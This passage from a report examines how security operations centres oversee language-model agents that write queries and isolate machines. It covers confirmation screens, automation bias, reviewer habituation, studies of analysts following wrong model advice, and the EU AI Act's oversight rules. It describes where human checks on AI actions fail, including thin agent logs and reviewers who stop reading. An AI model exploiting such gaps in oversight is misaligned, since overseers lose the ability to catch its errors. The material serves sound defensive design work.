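Before letting an action run automatically, a SOC can begin with a report-only period, in which the system records what it would have done. Defender's audit mode, described earlier, works like this. The lower the error rate the SOC can accept, the longer the period should last. If 1% of proposed isolations are wrong, the SOC needs to review 299 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95). At 14 actions a day, the number in the simulation of automatic response, that takes about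 three weeks. During that time, people have to judge every proposal and contain any real attacks themselves.

A tested way to undo a command limits the harm from mistakes that the checks miss. Before relying on the undo for device isolation, the team should isolate a test laptop, release it and confirm that it works normally. Before changing a firewall rule, the system should save the old rule and have a way to restore it that does not depend on the connection the new rule might cut.

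Under the earlier rule for acting without approval, the threshold for a central server with H = 50 and D = 9 was 0.85. If the team can reliably restore the server within six minutes, including the time it takes to notice the mistake, H falls to 5 and the threshold to 5/14 = 0.36.

### Where a model is not needed

Some checks become unnecessary if the model does not write the query. Elastic's security team uses stored queries for every question that a query can settle and reserves language models for ambiguous alerts. When an alert concerns an internet address, a fixed workflow runs up to 16 queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known systems. If one finds a match, the workflow closes the alert without using a model. For the remaining alerts, the workflow collects information from more than 20 sources and gives it to a model for an initial judgement.

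Elastic gives cost and speed as reasons, and also says that a model can invent facts and reason inconsistently. The vendor claims that an investigation that used to take 30 minutes now takes less than three, but Elastic doesn't report how often alerts are wrongly closed.

A fixed query can also be wrong, and it repeats the mistake every time it runs. One of Elastic's queries closes an alert if an employee made a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours. An attacker who controls that employee's laptop, or shares the office's internet address, may also pass this check. The workflow can apply such a query only to the alert types Elastic's engineers have chosen, so the protection depends on their choices. A team can at least test a stored query thoroughly once, but it can't do that for a query that a model writes anew for each request.

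For the example request, a SOC could store a tested query for "machines that connected to an address", with blanks for the address, the start and the end. The model would only choose this query and fill in the blanks. It could not then confuse LocalIP with RemoteIP or reverse a condition, but it could still enter the wrong dates or choose the stored query for incoming connections.

### Which errors get through

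Applied to the running request in the order described, the checks stop different mistakes:

| Mistake | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Parser |
| Invented column, DestinationIP | Schema check |
| No time condition | Compulsory time limit |
| LocalIP instead of RemoteIP | Known event: SCAN-1 is missing from the results |
| `!=` instead of `==` | A machine known not to match, or the limit on targets |
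| Past seven days instead of the calendar week | Description in words, or the records of LAPTOP-1 and LAPTOP-3 |
| Old entry of a reinstalled laptop | Dry run |
| MAIL-1 among the targets | Preview, if the reader recognises the mail server |
| LAPTOP-9 instead of LAPTOP-2, after a change of address | None of these checks |
| A compromised machine that left no record | None of these checks |

LAPTOP-9 now holds the internal address that LAPTOP-2 had on Friday. The query and its description are correct. The preview shows an ordinary laptop, and the dry run confirms that the tool can isolate it. To catch this mistake, the system needs a specific rule that rejects any match between an address and a machine unless a DHCP record shows that the machine held the address at the time of the connection.

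No such rule can find a machine that left no record. A test connection from a monitored laptop would succeed and make the search look complete, even if a device with no sensor, on a part of the network where the firewall keeps no logs, had been contacting the server all week.

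## When human confirmation catches mistakes

Confirmation, a person's approval of a specific query or action before it runs, is the usual safeguard against mistakes that software cannot find. In the running request, "Isolate the machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week", a change of address put LAPTOP-9 on the isolation list instead of LAPTOP-2, and no software check detected the error. An analyst who knows that LAPTOP-9 was still in its box on Friday would stop the action.

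The argument for confirmation has four premises:

1. The error is visible in what the reviewer sees.
2. The reviewer can recognise it.
3. The reviewer looks.
4. The delay costs less than the errors it prevents.

The first three multiply. Suppose 90% of wrong actions are visible on the confirmation screen, the reviewer could recognise 80% of those, and the reviewer actually looks 70% of the time. Confirmation then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50% of the wrong actions. The figures are invented, but a safeguard that works fairly well at each point can still miss half of the mistakes.

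### What appears on the screen

A confirmation box that reads "Isolate 4 devices?" gives a reviewer no details to check. A list of names is much better, but it includes only the machines that the system selected. If the requester meant the calendar week by "last week" but the system searched the past seven days, LAPTOP-1 would be missing from the list, and the reviewer would have to think of it unprompted. Confirmation is therefore better at stopping an unnecessary isolation than at finding a machine that the query missed, even though missing a machine usually does more harm.

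Records of what an agent did can also leave out what a reviewer needs. Microsoft tells customers to review the decisions of six preview agents for Security Copilot before acting on their outputs. Three of the agents sort alerts, and the others prepare software updates, threat briefings and changes to access policies. The product shows each run as a map of steps, with the skill title, status, duration and time for each step. Microsoft says that the map does not summarize the actions at each step in depth, and suggests that users infer the purpose from titles such as "SummarizeFindingAgent". A reviewer who relied on the map alone could not tell whether a step examined the right account, though the agent's reasoning is available elsewhere in the product.

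These agents also store feedback and apply it to later runs. In Microsoft's example, an analyst tells the phishing agent not to flag emails from hrtools.com, a training supplier, unless a link leads to malware. The agent doesn't summarise how it interpreted the feedback. If it stored the rule about the supplier but lost the exception for malware, it could dismiss a malicious email from that domain months later. An administrator can read and edit the stored feedback, but the analyst doesn't see any misreading when it would be easiest to correct.

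### Can the reviewer recognise the error?

Microsoft's application card for Copilot in Defender describes the product's uses and limits. In it, Microsoft says the team at the government agency mentioned earlier covers more ground "without additional training overhead" because Copilot writes queries for junior analysts who don't yet know KQL well. That is hard to reconcile with the card's instruction to always review, test and validate generated code, as users would any code they did not write themselves.

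To validate a KQL query, an analyst needs much of the training that, according to the first statement, the agency can do without.

Reading a query is easier than writing it, but even researchers who published a query with LocalIP in place of RemoteIP evidently overlooked the mistake.

The analyst can also review a plain-language restatement of the query. This helps most with the parts of the request that the analyst understands, such as the dates and the direction of the connection, and less with the choice of table. "Searched the network activity of devices with a Defender sensor" is an accurate description, but the analyst will notice the omission only if they know that the company also has devices without one.

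The analyst could also review the query's results instead of reading the query. Someone who sees MAIL-1 among the targets may well recognise the mail server without knowing any KQL. But the analyst has to know the company's machines, which a new analyst may also not, and an empty result contains nothing to recognise.

Finally, a more experienced colleague could do the review. In Microsoft's example, the junior analysts hunt alongside senior ones, and according to the card, a qualified analyst should review recommendations before consequential decisions such as containment. This resolves the conflict for actions, which are relatively few, but soon becomes impractical for searches. If six junior analysts each run 30 queries a day and a senior colleague spends two minutes on each query, the reviews take six hours a day. Junior analysts therefore have to validate most everyday searches themselves,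 although they are the least able to do so.

In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, some practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output, although others considered the models most helpful for junior staff. One security chief praised his SIEM's query generator because, he said, "I don't need any technical knowledge".

Some errors are easy to recognise. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that two doctoral researchers spent in the SOC of a multinational company, with 18 participants. The researchers built a query generator from examples on the SIEM vendor's website. It could not take in the details of an alert, so it filled the queries with generic or invented values. Analysts complained about this and reported similar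 trouble with the vendor's own generator.

The researchers then added a field for pasting in log records and a store of the analysts' own queries, and analysts used the tool more. These changes may not fully explain the increase, because the SOC's director had also instructed analysts to contribute examples. The study shows that analysts reject queries that visibly don't fit their work. It does not measure how many plausible but wrong queries they accepted, before or after the changes.

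### An experiment with wrong advice

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, come closer to measuring this. They had 34 people classify emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 classify network traffic as normal or an intrusion. Everyone worked on some cases alone and on others with a language model they could question. The phishing group used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion group used GPT-4.

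| | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score alone | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| F1 score with the model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers corrected on the model's advice | 14 | 14 |
| Right answers abandoned on the model's advice | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The models helped overall, since people corrected 28 answers and changed only eight from right to wrong. But whether confirmation works depends on how people respond when the model is wrong. In the intrusion task, 13% of the model's answers were wrong, or about six out of 48. In five cases, a participant who had been right adopted the model's mistake. If the two counts refer to the same answers, people resisted wrong advice at most once in six.

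Six answers are far too few for a reliable rate, and nobody in the intrusion group was a professional security analyst. The group always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of their improvement. But the group resembles the junior analysts in Microsoft's example, because its members understood computers and knew what an intrusion was but had no hands-on experience detecting one.

In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues also estimated the effect of the model's tone. The odds that participants followed its advice were about 4.8 times as high when it gave a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", as when it hedged (coefficient 1.57, e^1.57 ≈ 4.8). A reviewer who relies on the model's certainty is relying on the same source that made the mistake. An analyst who reads "These four machines are compromised" should base approval of their isolation on the records, not on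 how certain the statement sounds.

### Automation bias and habituation

Even a reviewer who could recognise an error may not look for it. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, has long described automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. This can lead to an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't report it, as when an analyst closes an alert after a search returns nothing. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contradicting evidence, as when an analyst approves isolating MAIL-1 even though that name is on the screen.

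Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Automation bias can affect the first request an analyst sees, while habituation develops with each additional one. If 2% of requests are wrong, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row are all correct (0.98⁵⁰). An analyst who read every line of those 50 found nothing to correct, and will probably read the next one less carefully. Skimming saves time on nearly every request and can do harm only on the rare wrong one, so it isn't simply laziness.

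A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that people use a model in daily life and it works, then use it at work and it works there too, until at some point "they skip the review, because it's easier". Other participants cited time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong as factors. They also thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with a machine. This is a problem for confirmation, which is partly meant to make someone responsible.

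A high approval rate alone does not prove that reviewers have stopped checking requests. When 2% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%, one who catches half of the mistakes approves 99%, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. The SOC could distinguish these reviewers by having software occasionally insert a request known to be wrong and block the action if someone approves it. Twenty such tests would give only a rough estimate of the share of mistakes a reviewer catches, but a better one than thousands of ordinary approvals would. If a reviewer caught ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

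### What analysts say and what they do

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* is based on interviews between January 2025 and April 2026 with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. The practitioners included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Participants in almost all the interviews rated over-reliance highest of the five risks the researchers asked about. Most said that people should check a model's output before it takes effect, and one described experienced colleagues who cross-check it by hand. A few admitted that they don't always check it themselves.

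Participants' admissions are probably more informative than their assurances, since the researchers warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check. Participants had also volunteered for a study about language models, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners worry about skipped reviews, but they can't show how often reviews are skipped.

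In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 chatbot messages that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% asked what a command does or how to write one, 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code or search patterns. Of the interactions, 41% consisted of a single question.

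Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and kept the important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, says in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. But analysts may have kept the decisions partly because the model lacked the access and information to make them. It had no connection to eSentire's internal systems, so it could not have isolated a machine. Policy also prohibited analysts from giving it confidential information, so it would have known little about the customer whose alert it was judging.

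The study also doesn't show whether analysts checked the answers. Singh and colleagues categorised the questions but not the model's replies, and an analyst who asked only one question may have verified the answer elsewhere or just believed it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such usage figures do not measure the quality or accuracy of investigations.

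The deployment at a university's SOC provides better evidence, because Banstola and colleagues could compare the assistant's draft for each of 108 tickets with the report that the analyst filed. Analysts used at least some of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets, but they agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. The counts in the study imply the following pattern for the verdicts:

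| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | not possible | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | not possible |

These analysts changed a third of the verdicts, and they deleted the recommended action from 34 of the 70 drafts that called an alert uncertain or malicious. In two of those cases, the action had already happened. The analysts often had information that the assistant lacked. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign came from one rule, which detects a type of network tunnel that students commonly set up on their own devices.

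But 34 of the 36 changes made the verdict less serious, and the analysts accepted every benign verdict. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. The study is good evidence that people resist unnecessary alarms, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so it can't show whether the analysts would have caught an attack that the assistant had dismissed.

Analysts' edits to the drafts also suggest an all-or-nothing decision. They kept at least 95% of the draft on 59 tickets and less than three quarters on 28. They sent the assistant a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and on six of those they asked for the raw evidence. Some of their checking would not appear in these records, because they could also read the evidence on the screen.

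Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust the assistant too much. However, they note that it was not an official system and that analysts used it at their own risk, so they had reason to be careful. The SOC's managers had also given it only to more experienced analysts, who they thought were less likely to miss incorrect information. By the last two weeks, one analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the assistant. It is unknown whether the same analysts would still change a third of the verdicts after a year of daily use with management's approval.

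### Two wrong actions a day

Suppose a SOC's staff review 200 approval requests a day, 2% of the requests are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those. Two of the four wrong requests then go ahead each day, or about 40 in a month of 20 working days.

At one minute per approval, the reviews take 200 minutes a day, or 100 minutes for each mistake they prevent. In the earlier example, a misread isolation led to 120 minutes of lost work and repairs, so the reviews would save only slightly more time than they take. One minute also allows little more than a glance. The fastest of the three regular users of the university's assistant took a median of 7.6 minutes to close a ticket, and at that pace 200 tickets would take about 25 hours. Closing a ticket involves more than approving an action, and the recorded times include interruptions, but carefully reviewing 200 requests a day would clearly take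 several people.

A second reviewer who also caught half of the mistakes, independently of the first, would stop one of the two that remain. This would add over three hours of work a day to prevent one wrong action. The second reviewer may also look less carefully, knowing that a colleague has already approved the request. One interview participant described a rule that two people must approve a playbook before its release. That is a better use of a second person, since a playbook runs many times after a single review.

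For individual actions, reviewing fewer of them and spending longer on each helps more. Suppose that 20 of the 200 requests are to isolate servers and the rest are to isolate laptops. As in the earlier examples, a wrong isolation causes 50 hours of lost work for a server and one hour for a laptop. The errors are spread evenly, so on average 0.4 wrong requests a day are for servers and 3.6 are for laptops. Suppose also that a five-minute review catches 90% of the mistakes and a one-minute review catches 50%.

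| Policy | Hours of review a day | Hours lost to wrong isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| One minute for every request | 3.3 | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| Five minutes for each server, none for laptops | 1.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 |

The third policy lets through more wrong actions than the second, 3.6 a day instead of 2, but nearly all of them affect only one laptop each. The experiment with wrong advice suggests that the five-minute reviews would catch fewer than 90% of the mistakes, but the third policy would cost no more than the second even if they caught only 51%.

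The table doesn't count the damage attackers can do while a correct isolation waits for approval, or the damage from a compromised machine that stays online because the system isolated another one. Leaving out the first makes confirmation look better than it is, while leaving out the second makes it look worse, so a SOC would need its own estimates of both.

### Approval before or reversal after

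Instead of waiting for approval, the system can act at once while a person supervises it and reverses its mistakes. One analyst in the interviews considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal."

If approval takes an average of five minutes in the example of 200 requests, the 196 correct isolations wait more than 16 hours in total, and attackers keep access to any compromised machines during that time. If the system acts at once and a supervisor reverses the four wrong isolations within half an hour, employees lose up to two hours of work. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since an hour of an attacker's access may cause no damage or a great deal, but approval delays many correct actions to stop a few wrong ones.

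Supervision also gives the reviewer more evidence. Before a laptop is isolated, the analyst has only the records and the model's reasoning. Ten minutes afterwards, the suspicious traffic may have stopped, or the laptop's owner may have called the help desk. The first three premises still apply to supervision, but a mistake is more likely to be noticed when someone outside the SOC can report it.

This advantage disappears when nobody notices the mistake. Microsoft says that none of its six preview agents takes an action that can't be undone. Its example is the three agents that change the status of alerts or incidents, which is easy to reverse. But someone first has to notice that the status is wrong, as with any wrongly closed alert.

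Reversing a mistake afterwards therefore works well for actions such as isolating an ordinary laptop or disabling an employee's account, because the person affected will complain. Approval beforehand is worth the delay when a mistake is hard to reverse, affects many people at once or goes unnoticed. So although isolating a laptop looks drastic and closing a serious alert does not, closing the alert needs approval more.

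### What a useful confirmation needs

The four premises also indicate what a confirmation request should contain. For LAPTOP-2 in the running request, it could look like this:

```
Isolate LAPTOP-2?

Target:    LAPTOP-2, ordinary laptop, 1 user (finance)
Effect:    no network access until an analyst releases it
Evidence:  connected to 203.0.113.7, Fri 20 Nov 14:40 [open record]
Period:    18 Nov 10:00 to 25 Nov 10:00, New York time
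Left out:  LAPTOP-1, connected Mon 16 Nov, before this period

[Isolate]  [Do not isolate, keep alert open]  [Change targets]
```

Showing the exact target and the expected effect makes errors visible. An analyst who doesn't know KQL can still judge whether an action should affect "one user" or "the company's email". The line about LAPTOP-1 partly solves the problem of missing machines by listing those that fell just outside the conditions, though it can't list a machine that left no record.

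The evidence should be the original record rather than the model's account of it. The screenshots that won over the university's analysts are such records, and a text-only model cannot invent them. An explanation is weaker evidence, and one practitioner in the interviews observed that a model's citations are not always reliable either. Hahn and colleagues mention earlier research on a security tool that explained its output. Analysts made little use of it, and it did not make them more accurate.

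Analysts must also be able to refuse an action without ending the investigation, which the middle button allows. If the only alternative to "Isolate" is "Cancel", and cancelling closes the request, an analyst who has doubts about one machine may approve all of them to avoid leaving an attacker online. Managers can also discourage refusals, for example by requiring a written justification for every refusal but not for approvals.

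Some designs make people think before they see the machine's answer. Singh and colleagues describe research in which delaying the answer reduced over-reliance but risked making people ignore good advice. When a request would isolate servers, the interface could first show the analyst the records and ask which ones to isolate, then reveal the system's list and highlight the differences. This takes longer, so it is practical only for a few requests a day.

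Keeping the number of requests low may be the hardest condition to meet. A majority of the practitioners interviewed wanted models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks. That is sensible for a single alert, but over a whole day each additional false alarm leaves less time for other reviews, and reviewers learn that most requests don't matter. If the 200 requests became 400 with the same staff, the time for each would fall from one minute to 30 seconds.

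### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

The guidance described earlier from CISA (the US cyber security agency) and its partners would limit agents to low-risk tasks, and Australia later advised requiring approval for high-impact actions. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which reviewing 20 servers was better than glancing at 200 machines. But the advice is about when to ask a person, so an organisation could follow it with a confirmation box that reads "Isolate 4 devices?" and gain very little.

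The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for the systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of.

Most SOC assistants probably fall outside this duty. The relevant high-risk category covers safety components used in operating critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and critical digital infrastructure. But according to recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A tool that isolates compromised computers would therefore not be high-risk under this category, even if an electricity company used it and a wrong isolation could interrupt the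 power supply.

This exception has limits. A recital guides the interpretation of the law but is not binding, and the word "solely" may exclude a product that also controls physical equipment. A security tool could also be high-risk for another reason, such as an employer using it to monitor and evaluate its workers' behaviour. The practitioners interviewed in Europe were confused about the law. One analyst was convinced there were no regulations, while an engineer called them "showstoppers" for automation. Article 14 generally does not cover an ordinary tool that isolates machines, so the vendor and the customer decide for themselves whether the person who clicks "Isolate" can see what will happen.
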